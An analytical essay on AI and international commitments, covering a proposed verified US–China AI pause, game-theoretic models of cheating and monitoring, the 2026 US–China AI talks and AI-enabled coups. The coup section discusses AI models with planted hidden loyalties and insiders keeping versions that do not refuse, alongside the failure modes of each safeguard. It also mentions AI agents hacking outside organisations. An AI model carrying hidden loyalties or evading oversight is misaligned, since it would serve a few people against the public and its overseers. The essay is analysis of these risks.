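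A harsher version would automatically shut down important assets, such as the power supply to military data centres, if their owner struck first. Similarly, under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, a complaint of serious non-compliance would bring back UN sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Without an override, a false alarm could be disastrous, but a state with a decisive advantage might use the override to escape punishment.

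All these mechanisms are speculative, and *Demonstrating Restraint* considers it very unlikely that the United States would accept them today. Its more modest suggestions for the nearer term are to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI systems should behave, appoint officials with a record of restraint, and give Congress more control over first strikes. Even these need careful drafting. For example, a 2014 bill would have required consultation over combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. An AI-enabled strike might involve no soldiers and last only a few hours, so similar wording might not cover it.

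### When the power to commit is dangerous

Tools for making promises credible could also start a race to make threats. In the example of Fearon's model, A and B bargain over a single prize worth 100, and war is worth 50 to A and 30 to B. If A irrevocably commits to accept at least 65, B does best to take the remaining 35. If B commits first to accept at least 45, A does best to take 55. Each therefore wants to commit before the other. If both commit at once, their demands total 110 and they fight, although many deals would have left both better off.

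Joint commitments are part of the answer to this race, which Forethought also fears. A treaty-following agent follows a text that both governments have agreed, and *Demonstrating Restraint* suggests that countries acting together may have stronger mechanisms than one acting alone. However, a method that makes agents follow a treaty might also make them follow one government's ultimatum. Maas and Olasunkanmi even suggest using treaty-following AI to strengthen mutual defence promises, which are partly promises to fight.

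A state's power to commit may also invite coercion. There is little point in threatening a government to extract a permanent concession if nobody would believe its promise to honor it. A government that can bind itself loses that protection. *Demonstrating Restraint* warns that its own proposals carry this risk and recommends that researchers concentrate on mechanisms suited to reasonable demands, such as respect for sovereignty. A lock that keeps missiles out of a rival's territory fits that description fairly well, but a deposit doesn't, because it could secure almost any promise, including one made under duress.

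*Demonstrating Restraint* argues that restraint would benefit the United States as well as its adversaries, because a preventive war would badly damage the country even if it won. Some American officials might still regard restraint as giving in to adversaries, but at times during the Cold War the United States designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for winning a nuclear war.

Strong commitments may also last too long. AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, so a permanent rule would have to pass from each generation to the next. One way is to make each system refuse to help build a successor without the rule. But people need to be able to correct mistakes in an AI system's goals, and this design would deliberately make that harder. It could also entrench badly chosen or malicious rules just as firmly as good ones.

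Temporary commitments avoid some of this danger. A rival that expects to catch up needs protection only until it does. A host could return a deposit some years after AI reaches an agreed milestone, leaving time to negotiate a new balance. Treaties can also include dates for review, amendment or expiry.

The three-period example shows that a temporary promise can be enough to prevent war. If A binds itself only for the second period, and leaves B 45 of that period's 100, B gets 145 in total even if it receives nothing in the third. A gets 155, so both do better than the 140 each expects from war. But this works only because A can give B enough before the third period. If B expects to lose its independence in the third period, A may be unable to give it enough in the second to make it wait.

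## Plan A: a verified US–China limit on AI development

Plan A, the central scenario of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026), is one of the most detailed proposals for a temporary commitment on AI. It is a recommendation rather than a forecast like the group's *AI 2027*. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, which would otherwise have arrived in 2030. They let AI improve slowly until 2035, when the best systems match top human experts, then pause for five years and restart in 2040.

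Each country declares its compute, and inspectors count the chips and audit the data centres. Companies may train models only in audited clusters and must publish their methods, though conversations with customers stay private. Each country regulates its own companies, and the other countries check that it does, with no global regulator.

80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, estimates that about 99 per cent of the compute that matters for AI is in data centres large enough to declare. The first verification equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and later equipment would add 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. Kokotajlo thinks a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep up with the open ones.

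AI systems do much of the plan's technical work. Separately trained AIs monitor one another, and during the pause vast numbers of expert-level AIs, perhaps thinking 100 times as fast as people, work on alignment. If they don't solve it by 2040, the pause can continue. The most important AI help therefore comes after the deal, which people have to reach while AI systems are still fairly weak.

### What kind of game the race is

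Whether inspection can sustain such a deal depends on how each government ranks four outcomes: both pause, both race, it races alone, or its rival races alone. If the danger is serious, pausing together is plainly better than racing together. It is harder to say whether a government would rather pause together or race alone.

*The Manhattan Trap* treats the race as a trust dilemma, in which a government would rather pause if it could be sure its rival would too, because a government that races alone may lose control of the AI it builds. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* similarly describes Plan A as an arms control deal that frees both countries from worrying that the other will race ahead. By contrast, *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model of a pause, assumes that each government would most like to race while its rival pauses.

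Gan's formulas show where the two views differ. In his example, survival is worth 1 to a government and control of advanced AI is worth another 4. If both governments pause or both race, they expect to split that control equally. If only one races, it gets all of it. Racing subtracts 0.8 from a government's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. A catastrophe destroys everything of value, and its probability is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if only one races and 40 per cent if both race. The last column of the table shows what changes if the probability is also 40 per cent when only one races.

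| Outcome for one government | Lone racer brings a 20% risk | Lone racer brings a 40% risk |
|---|---|---|
| It races while its rival pauses | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| It pauses while its rival races | 0.6 | 0.4 |

When the risk is 20 per cent, a government does better by racing alone than by pausing together with its rival, so each will cheat if it can get away with it. Assurance that the rival will pause doesn't help, because a government that is certain of this gains 0.7 by cheating, more than the 0.4 it gains by racing against a rival that races. When the risk is 40 per cent, a government would rather pause as long as it thinks its rival is at least two-thirds likely to do the same, and good evidence could persuade it of that. With these payoffs, pausing together becomes better than racing alone when the risk passes 34 per cent.

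The two views therefore differ largely over how dangerous it is to race alone, and the two governments may disagree about this too. If Washington puts the risk at 20 per cent and Beijing at 40, Beijing only needs reassurance that Washington is complying, but monitoring has to deter Washington from cheating. A shared AI forecast could help if it showed both governments that the risk was above the threshold, but it would make cheating more attractive if it showed that the risk was lower than they had feared.

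### Why the time to respond shrinks

Gan works out what would deter cheating in the harder game, where a leader and a follower both freeze their AI once it can automate machine-learning engineering. The follower is six months behind. If it secretly resumed work on the first day of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up. That is twice its lag, because about four-fifths of its initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and this source runs out as the gap closes.

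The freeze stops AI models from improving but lets both countries keep building data centres. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. In his model, four times the compute only doubles the pace of research, so research capacity doubles every year. A secret programme that starts later therefore moves faster. After two years of pause, the gap between the two countries' AI models is the same as on the first day, but the follower needs only 5.7 months to catch up, and the leader has half as long to respond as it had at the start.

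To deter cheating, monitoring must reduce its expected payoff below the 2.5 from pausing. Successful cheating has a payoff of 3.2. If the leader discovers the cheating in time and restarts its own programme, both countries race and the cheating country gets 1.0. With a chance q of discovery, the expected payoff from cheating is 3.2 − 2.2q, which falls to 2.5 when q is about 32 per cent. Monitoring can therefore deter a rational country from cheating even if about two in three attempts would succeed.

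Discoveries in the model arrive at random, at an average rate of m per month, so the chance of at least one in a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). This chance reaches 32 per cent when mw is 0.383, so halving the window doubles the monitoring needed. Monitoring lowers each government's payoff by 27m, and a government will accept a loss of no more than 1.5, which is what it gains when both pause instead of racing.

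| Months into the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Discoveries needed per month | Cost to each government | Worth paying? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | 1.80 | No |

The cost reaches 1.5 at month 18.9, when the window is 6.9 months long. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that, but both governments would rather race than pay for them.

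Gan then changes the inputs one at a time:

| Change to the example | Last month at which the pause holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Follower matches the leader's safety research, with verification | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cannot start |
| Leader needs two months to restart after a discovery | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
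| Follower has as much compute as the leader | Cannot start |

Matched safety research makes the pause safer, which raises the payoff from pausing together from 2.5 to 2.6. This makes cheating less tempting and increases the amount each government will spend on monitoring. Gan's pause is due to last 36 months. From month 31.8, the scheduled restart would come before a cheat could catch up, so that figure doesn't mark a collapse of the pause.

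### Could the deal last five years?

Plan A's pause lasts 60 months, about three times as long as the 18.9 months in Gan's main example. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because compute grows much more slowly during Plan A's pause. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, cites the plan's figure for compute growth after 2034, which is 0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year. At 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, compute doubles every 18 months instead of every six.

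Plan A's aim of helping other countries reach the frontier, partly through published research, also makes the deal harder to sustain. By 2035 there may be no clear leader, in which case any secret progress would immediately put the cheater ahead. Whether the deal holds then depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive. Gan measures this by how long a full-speed programme would need to build the lead at the start of the pause. If it would need 12 months, his formula gives a deal that holds until month 12.4. With Plan A's slower growth, the same formula extends this to about month 31, still only half the pause. The deal can last until the scheduled restart if a decisive lead takes 18 months to build, but it cannot start if six months is enough.

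The model's results depend heavily on its inputs. Gan says he has no evidence to guide the values he gives to survival and control. The monitoring cost of 27 is also an assumption, and the speed of AI progress and the follower's catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project's judgements. The monitoring cost covers only resources and leaves out the risk that inspections will reveal military secrets, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle.

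Some of the results are also odd. When Gan uses the much higher risks from the AI Futures Project's scenario, the deal works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before then, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather let a cheater go ahead than restart, so its threat to restart isn't credible. In the main example, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the frozen leader, but the leader still reaches expert-level AI first, in month 39.6. The follower gains from cheating only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because it can use that lead before the leader recovers.

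The finding that the window shrinks is more robust than any of the dates, because it holds whenever compute grows while the models stay frozen. Cheaper monitoring can offset the shrinkage. If inspection really adds only 1 per cent to the cost of a data centre, governments might be willing to pay for far more of it than they do in Gan's example.

But the window could also be much shorter than the model suggests. Gan's countries pause when AI can automate engineering, but Plan A's main pause comes later, when AI matches top experts in every field. Compute grows about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033 in Plan A, and about 100-fold again by 2040. Davidson reports Plan A's estimate that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year without the deal would take about two weeks in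 2033 and less than a day in 2040. In Gan's example, the monitoring required for even a one-week window would cost each government about 45, thirty times what it gains from the pause.

Davidson leans towards the opposite approach, in which governments stop building data centres and let algorithms improve slowly. This would stop Gan's window from shrinking, because it shrinks as compute grows. But algorithms leak to secret projects more easily than chips do. Davidson also thinks it is probably safer to make AI more capable by adding compute, since very large models can do their reasoning in text that people can read. He would still limit compute first, because governments could build more data centres later if they changed their minds, but would be reluctant to destroy any they had already built.

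### Destroying the computers

Under Plan A, the United States and China each build their new data centres where the other can easily destroy them. The United States builds in Mongolia, and China builds in Canada. The chips also stop working unless they keep receiving encrypted permission from the rival country. If either country cheats, both lose the data centres built since the deal, and any race resumes with roughly the compute they had before it. The plan's term for this is mutually assured compute destruction.

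Davidson worries most that a country that had been cheated would not carry out its threat to destroy both countries' data centres. Suppose the United States cheats in 2040, when it has 35 per cent of the world's compute and China has 20 per cent. Each country also keeps a reserve that its rival cannot destroy, in proportion to the compute it owned before the deal. The United States holds 80 per cent of these reserves and China holds 8 per cent. If China carried out the threat, its compute would fall from more than half of America's to a tenth. China would also lose much of its economy, because the chip factories and robots that could rebuild the data centres would have to be destroyed too. Even then, the United States might already have copied its improved models to somewhere safe, so China could reasonably decide to race instead.

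In Gan's model, a country that discovers cheating responds by restarting its own research, which is worth 1.0 to it, compared with 0.6 for waiting. The threat to restart is therefore easy to believe, whereas carrying out a threat to wreck its own economy would take a much stronger motive, such as a firm belief that an intelligence explosion would be a disaster whoever started it. Davidson points out that presidents change and public support may fade.

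He suggests taking the decision away from people as compute grows, by programming highly reliable AI systems to bomb the data centres when they detect a violation. This would remove the hesitation, but also the last chance to catch a mistake. Even a system with a 2 per cent chance of a false alarm each year would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one during the five-year pause.

### When the evidence is ambiguous

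Mistakes can undermine the deal even if nobody destroys anything. Gan assumes that every discovery is true and public. Suppose instead that there is a 10 per cent chance that a false alarm ends the pause and restarts the race. Pausing together is then worth 0.9 × 2.5 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 2.35. If the value of cheating is unchanged, the deal in his main example lasts until about month 8 instead of month 18.9.

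*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical post on LessWrong, contrasts this situation with nuclear deterrence. Radar stations can detect a missile launch, and each side knows that the other can detect one. A dangerous advance in AI gives no such signal. The post compares detecting one to having a quarrelsome panel of experts agree on whether anyone has launched missiles. A country that depends less on AI than its rival could also exploit this ambiguity, claiming a violation in bad faith and using the deal to cripple the rival's economy.

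The post's main criticism is that Plan A has no procedure for settling disagreements short of destruction. It quotes a 2031 dispute from the scenario, in which a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to keep learning on the job. China's regulators think the method is fine, but American regulators want to ban it because safety cases depend on studying a model before release, and a model that keeps learning could gain new abilities afterwards. The American president calls Xi Jinping, they bargain and threaten, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too.

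Treaties usually limit this sort of contest of strength. The post cites the World Trade Organization, whose dispute system is supposed to produce different results than raw power would. A government asked to put its economy at a rival's mercy would want to know in advance how disputes would end. But a tie-breaking rule that suited the United States would probably not suit China.

Kokotajlo replied in the comments that his team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better design. He argued that open research and the threat of destroying compute would be better than the present situation, even if governments had to muddle through each dispute. He may be right, but he didn't show that governments would sign a deal with so little structure, and the critic repeated that they would hesitate.

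In the 2031 dispute, the two sides disagreed about how dangerous the company's research was. An AI inspector would not have settled this, because the research was public and both sides knew what the company had done. AI systems could help by quickly running experiments on the new method that both sides could repeat. AI mediators could also take the two governments through hundreds of hypothetical disputes before they signed, and help them write rules for the cases on which they agreed. That would leave fewer disputes for the presidents, though somebody would still need the authority to decide the unforeseen ones.

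Inspectors are more useful when the facts are unclear, for example when a data centre's records don't match its power use. Speed matters here, since in Gan's main example a one-month delay between discovery and response shortens the deal from 18.9 months to 14.8. An AI could examine the records in hours, but leaders might then spend weeks deciding how to respond.

### Equipment that does not exist yet

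Much of the verification technology is still immature. Plan A accepts that slow progress on it would make the plan riskier and more expensive, but still preferable to the alternatives. Kokotajlo urges engineers to start now on verification devices and on kits that would restrict existing data centres to serving users.

AI could speed up this work, but it could also help governments cheat. Davidson warns that a government could use millions of expert-level AIs to search for weaknesses in the verification system. He proposes that AI systems worldwide refuse such requests, but acknowledges that this would be difficult because the people strengthening the system have to study the same weaknesses.

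Better equipment for watching data centres would achieve little if someone found a way to build dangerous AI on modest hardware. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement expected this to happen and wanted governments to restrict the spread of research, with the US and China stationing officials in each other's laboratories. Another reader objected that both governments would then know the efficient method and could secretly use it. Kokotajlo was open to stricter limits but feared they would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

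### Whether China would want the deal

Plan A assumes that China would sign because it was falling behind. The critical post questions this, putting the American lead in AI models at perhaps eight months and listing many industries in which China leads, including batteries, power plants and industrial robots. A confident, rising country might not believe it was about to lose a race, even if it was. Kokotajlo conceded that this would weaken China's reason to sign, but said it would strengthen America's, since the party falling behind has more reason to want a deal.

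Gan's model implies the opposite. If the leader would control 60 per cent of the prize instead of half, the deal lasts only until month 2.9, because the follower gains less from a pause that freezes it in second place. The two views differ because Kokotajlo thinks a race would leave the follower further and further behind, while Gan gives the follower the same share whether the two countries race or pause. A trusted forecast of how the gap would develop could therefore affect China's interest in a deal.

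Forecasts can't create the political will for Plan A, however. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that a scenario cannot stress-test a policy if it assumes the political transformation the policy depends on. He reports that individual authors gave Plan A a 3 to 15 per cent chance of happening, and that their analysis gave the agreement about a 48 per cent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. 80,000 Hours puts the authors' odds at 5 to 20 per cent for Plan A or something like it. Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe even if Plan A happens, but considers every alternative worse.

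He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress, so slowing American progress would also slow China's. Gan's simulations give this some support. In them, if the leader pauses alone for 12 months and spends the time on safety research, the probability of a global catastrophe falls from 80 to 29 per cent, compared with 27 per cent for a 12-month joint pause. These figures assume that the first country to reach the most advanced level then makes the other's AI safe as well. Without that assumption, the risk is 94 per cent when the leader pauses alone.

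The follower overtakes the leader after 12 months, so the United States would have about a year to bring China into a deal. If the United States published its research in the meantime, as Plan A recommends, China would catch up sooner.

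## The US–China talks on AI in 2026

Plan A depends on the governments of the United States and China, which spent much of 2026 talking about AI. By early December, they had agreed to warn each other of serious AI incidents and to keep humans involved in military decisions, but they had announced no limit on AI development. Their talks offer some evidence about which obstacle, if removed, would lead to a stronger deal.

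### From Beijing to Shenzhen

Officials from the two countries met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. That November, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans must always control nuclear weapons. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun et al., 2026) recounts this history and reports that Xi and Donald Trump agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to launch an intergovernmental dialogue.

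The new dialogue began in September, during trade talks in the United States. China's Commerce Ministry announced it on 24 September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trump then hosted Xi at the White House, and both governments published what they had agreed. According to the texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the governments would exchange views on risks and benefits, hold another round by November and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's name for AI in general, while Beijing called them the "AI Dialogue".

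US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to share good practice in testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Six days later, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres.

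Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that AI should never carry out major military actions on its own. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Trump also announced "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what they would be or when the two sides would negotiate them.

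The Taiwanese outlet United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("US–China AI dialogue begins") that the next round of the dialogue would be on 27 November, but it is unclear whether it took place. Trump and Xi are due to meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December. *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, lists AI regulation among the subjects.

### Each side sees the danger in the other

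Neither government denies that AI is dangerous. Trump called it "almost completely good" in Shenzhen, but added that it had some bad elements and needed watching. Bessent sees the danger mainly in Chinese models, which he blames for AI-based cyberattacks, and thinks the best defence is having American labs at the frontier. The Center for American Progress, an American think tank, suggests in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that the Chinese Communist Party believes it can control its own labs and worries more about an American company rushing out an uncontrollable model.

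If that is right, a hotline suits both governments but a joint limit doesn't. Washington expects to become safer by staying ahead, while Beijing expects to become safer if American companies are restrained.

The two sides have also not agreed on which dangers count as security threats. Before the September talks, a post from the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV set two conditions. The United States would have to distinguish security threats from technological competition, and prove that any rules applied equally to its own companies. The Center for American Progress considers the second condition largely met, because Washington had already delayed or restricted some American models but no Chinese ones.

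The first condition is harder to meet. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to CCTV, put it at the top of the November agenda in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the US–China AI dialogue will discuss in November"). The two sides would first define what counts as a major risk and as a serious loss of control. They would then decide which incidents to report, how fast, and what should happen if a government failed to report one. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor who asks whether a stolen model or a market crash would count as an "incident", and who would be at each end of the line.

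AI mediators could take both governments through hypothetical incidents to find where their definitions differ, as they could with disputes under Plan A.

Fear of cheating and the difficulty of verification have had less chance to matter, because the talks have not produced a limit on which anyone could cheat. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the military understanding will work. An outsider could hardly distinguish a commander who considers an AI's recommendation from one who approves every recommendation within two seconds. The two governments started with a promise that is almost impossible to check, which suggests that it demands little of them. If a shortage of verification tools were the main obstacle, we would expect them to have started with promises they could check.

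### Would either side pause?

On 8 September, Bessent explained why he rejected a pause: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Taken literally, this describes a trust dilemma in which proof that China was pausing would remove his objection. The Center for American Progress notes that his statement could also mean that nothing China did would change the American position.

Later statements fit the second reading better. Frudd (2026), in the Epoch Times article *Bessent*, quotes the Treasury Secretary as saying "We must stay ahead" and Trump as saying "whoever wins SI wins". A government that believes this may prefer racing alone to a joint pause, in which case proof of Chinese restraint would not persuade it to pause.

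In his reported remarks, Xi called for human control and cooperation on safety but did not offer to pause. The CCTV post went a little further and raised the possibility of joint testing and regulation of capabilities that could cause serious harm. It contained no promise to stop if the United States stops.

A public offer of that kind would help show whether a government wants a mutual pause. A government that wants one would risk little by making the offer, but a government that wants to race would risk having it accepted. Neither government has made such an offer, which is weak evidence that neither wants a pause. A government that wants one might still stay silent if it thought nobody could verify the deal, or if it expected the offer to make it look weak at home.

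American domestic politics creates pressure both for and against an AI agreement with China. Trump told a reporter that he wanted moderate safety rules, but not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". At the midterm elections, voters from both parties opposed unlimited growth in data centres, and one Democratic member of Congress, Yassamin Ansari, called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development. But KJZZ links the criticism of data centres to noise and environmental damage, so many of these voters may want fewer data centres nearby without wanting a treaty with China. Trump said after the elections that he would keep pushing for more data centres.

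Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, argues that Trump's confidence in the US lead in AI gives him more room to approve talks. Chan also considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future. These judgements are compatible because a leading state gives up little by talking but could lose its lead by accepting limits on its AI.

The advantage Washington expects from winning the AI race seems to be what keeps it from agreeing to a pause. Beijing's position is harder to judge because the United States has not publicly made an offer that would show whether China prefers a pause.

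### Seven years of unofficial talks

Experts have been meeting for much longer than officials have. Brookings and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have held 14 rounds of talks on AI and security since October 2019 and published three reports on AI terminology. Xiao, who works at the Tsinghua centre, writes that many experts on both sides have similar concerns about where AI is heading.

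These talks let people explore ideas that governments are not ready to propose. In the Tsinghua collection, published in June 2026, Sun suggested extending the Biden–Xi principle on nuclear weapons to other strategic systems, starting with unofficial talks on what the principle should cover. The November understanding on military AI took a similar approach, though there is no evidence that Sun's proposal led to it.

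However, the participants cannot commit their governments, and agreement among experts reaches officials slowly. After seven years of work, including three reports on terminology, the Chinese side's first item for the official talks was still how to define a major risk.

### Warnings that leaders already had

The record of 2026 supports the sceptical view that AI would do little to help countries agree to restrain it, because leaders lack the will rather than the information. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had hacked outside organisations. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international efforts to slow the automation of AI development, and both companies endorsed the letter. Trump and Xi had this information when they met in September, but they set up a hotline and continued to compete. On this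 view, better forecasts or more trustworthy inspectors would only give leaders a clearer picture of risks they have already decided to accept.

The sceptic can also argue from political psychology that people discount unwelcome findings. In *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968), the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that decision-makers tend to fit new information into their existing beliefs. This can be rational, since nobody could make sense of events without some prior theory. But a leader who already thinks of AI as a race will tend to see a rogue model as a reason to speed up development, or to keep China behind if the leader distrusts China.

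These two arguments have different implications because evidence can help only if a leader has misread the danger, and only if it arrives in the right form. Jervis suggested that people more easily absorb contradictory information into an old belief when it comes bit by bit than all at once. An incident channel that delivered one modest warning a month could therefore leave both governments' beliefs unchanged. The Center for American Progress proposed that American experts brief Chinese officials on the whole Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI's agents had broken into another company, and take their questions. This would be closer to presenting the evidence all at once.

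Jervis also observed that people tend to see other states' behaviour as more planned and coordinated than it is. This tendency is a good argument for the hotline. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power network by accident, Beijing might well assume that Washington had ordered it. Xiao also warns that governments may mistake system failures for hostile intent.

The best reply to the sceptic is that verification can create the political will for a deal. A leader who cannot check whether a rival is showing restraint cannot responsibly choose restraint, and has little reason to spend political effort on it. Once a reliable check exists, advisers who favour a deal have something to propose, and people can test the claim that "the Chinese won't pause".

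### Three inspections or seven

The nuclear test ban negotiations are a partial test of this reply, because some kinds of explosion were much easier to detect than others. American aircraft picked up debris from the first Soviet test in 1949, and both sides could monitor atmospheric tests from outside the other's territory. Small underground explosions were harder to detect, because they could look like earthquakes on a seismometer. A ban on all tests therefore seemed to require inspectors who could visit the sites of suspicious tremors.

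In December 1962, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev wrote to President Kennedy offering two or three inspections a year. He believed that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had said two to four would be enough. Kennedy replied that the only numbers Dean had mentioned were eight to ten. The United States later came down to seven. But Khrushchev, who felt misled and suspected inspectors would spy, refused to go above three and eventually withdrew his offer.

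The value of three or seven inspections depended on how many tremors were suspicious. Suppose 100 tremors a year could have been explosions and one of them was. Seven inspections chosen at random would have a 7 per cent chance of finding it. If better instruments reduced the suspicious tremors to 20, three inspections would have a 15 per cent chance. In this example, better instruments would have improved detection more than raising the number of inspections from three to seven. A shared record of the negotiations could also have prevented the quarrel over what Dean had said, though it would not have settled how many inspections to allow.

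In July 1963, negotiators in Moscow set aside underground nuclear tests, which neither side could monitor without inspectors. Within two weeks they agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could monitor on its own.

The timing fits the sceptic's view better. In 1959, 1961 and 1962, the United States proposed bans limited to tests it could monitor from outside, and the Soviet Union refused each time. After the last refusal, detection did not improve enough to explain the eventual agreement. But the Cuban missile crisis had brought the two countries close to nuclear war in October 1962, and the Soviet Union's relations with China were getting worse. Political will largely determined when the two sides agreed, although the available verification shaped what they could agree on.

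The partial test ban also shows how a limited agreement can let an arms race continue. The United States and the Soviet Union moved their tests underground, and the United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. With less fallout in the air, the public had less reason to demand a complete ban. A hotline and a promise about military AI could likewise reduce the pressure for limits on AI development.

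A frightening event can change leaders' minds within months, as the missile crisis did. If leaders suddenly want a deal, they may again have to leave out whatever they cannot check, which supports Kokotajlo's call to start work on verification equipment now.

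## AI-enabled coups and collusion: coordination against everyone else

The governments of the United States and China could reach a deal that benefits them both but harms people who had no part in it. So could two AI companies, or a president and a few generals. The problems that keep rivals from agreeing also hinder conspirators. They can't be sure who sympathises with them, may quarrel over how to divide the gains, and have little reason to trust one another's promises. AI systems that solve these problems for diplomats could also solve them for a cartel or a group planning a coup.

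### Small groups and large ones

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why a few people with a common interest often defeat a much larger number. Suppose a proposed rule would earn five companies £5 million each and cost a million households £30 each. The households would lose £30 million in total, more than the £25 million the companies would gain. But any one of the companies could pay for a £1 million lobbying campaign alone and still gain £4 million. No household would spend £1 million to save £30, and a small contribution would make no noticeable difference, so each household does best to leave campaigning against the rule to others.

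Cheaper coordination could help either the companies or the households. If finding and consulting each household costs £40, organising a million of them costs £40 million, which is more than they stand to lose. If AI cuts the cost to £1 per household, organising them becomes worthwhile. The companies gain almost nothing from the same saving, because getting five companies to talk was never expensive.

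However, the households would still be tempted to let others pay. An assurance contract, which collects money only if enough people sign up, removes the risk of paying for a campaign that never starts, but a household can still refuse to sign and hope that enough others do. The companies face different obstacles if, for example, they want to fix prices, because they have to avoid detection by regulators and stop one another from cheating. A confidential AI mediator could help them avoid detection, and an AI inspector could help them prevent cheating.

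AI coordination tools differ in whether they help small or large groups more. Facilitation for thousands of people mainly helps large groups, while secret negotiation and monitoring could help small groups more. Forethought notes that small cliques already find it easier to identify and act on their shared interests, and that tyrants have tried to limit people's ability to network.

### Seizing power with fewer helpers

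Coups have usually needed many willing helpers. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow, but the coup collapsed within days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building. Recruiting helpers also risks exposure. If each person in a plot has a 2 per cent chance of giving it away, a plot of 50 has about a 36 per cent chance of staying secret, compared with about 90 per cent for a plot of five.

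In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought argue that advanced AI could remove this protection, even in established democracies. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him, leaving nobody to refuse an illegal order. The head of an AI company, who commands no troops, could put a hidden loyalty into models that the armed forces later use. A few insiders could also keep for themselves an AI far better than people at hacking, weapons design and political strategy, which would give them the equivalent of an enormous expert staff that would not resign or leak to the press.

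Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose safeguards for AI companies and governments. The table sets out the main ones, with a way each might fail.

| Safeguard | What it should prevent | How it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Companies make their AI refuse to help anyone seize power, including their own leaders | Insiders using the AI for a coup | Insiders keep a version that does not refuse |
| Experts audit AI systems for hidden loyalties | A company's leader controlling systems that others use | The audit misses the loyalty |
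| Companies share their most capable systems with several other institutions | A few people having exclusive access | More people can misuse the systems |
| Governments require their AI to obey the law as well as orders | A head of state using AI to replace officials who would refuse | The head of state changes the law or its interpretation |
| Armed forces buy AI from several independent suppliers | One hidden loyalty controlling the whole force | The suppliers or their systems work together |

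Using several AI suppliers lowers the chance that the whole force is compromised but raises the chance that part of it is. Suppose each supplier's AI has a 5 per cent chance of having a hidden loyalty. With one supplier, the chance that the whole force is compromised is 5 per cent. With three suppliers and independent risks, the chance that all three are compromised falls to about 0.01 per cent, but the chance that at least one is compromised rises to 14 per cent. That trade-off is worthwhile if the two sound systems can defeat the third.

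A leader who wanted to seize power could try to remove the safeguards first. Davidson and his co-authors acknowledge this, but argue that some safeguards could not be removed by one person, and that trying to remove others would at least be conspicuous. They also see an advantage in acting early, because while nobody knows who will be in a position to seize power, even powerful people have reason to support rules that would stop their rivals.

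This is an argument about future AI systems, and no experiment has tested it. Armies today can't operate without people, so a leader who wanted a fully loyal force would first have to replace many of them. That would be hard to hide, and legislators could insist on safeguards before funding it. A rival government would also have reason to care, because a leading state's assurances about how it will use its AI could mean little after a coup.

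### High prices without an agreement

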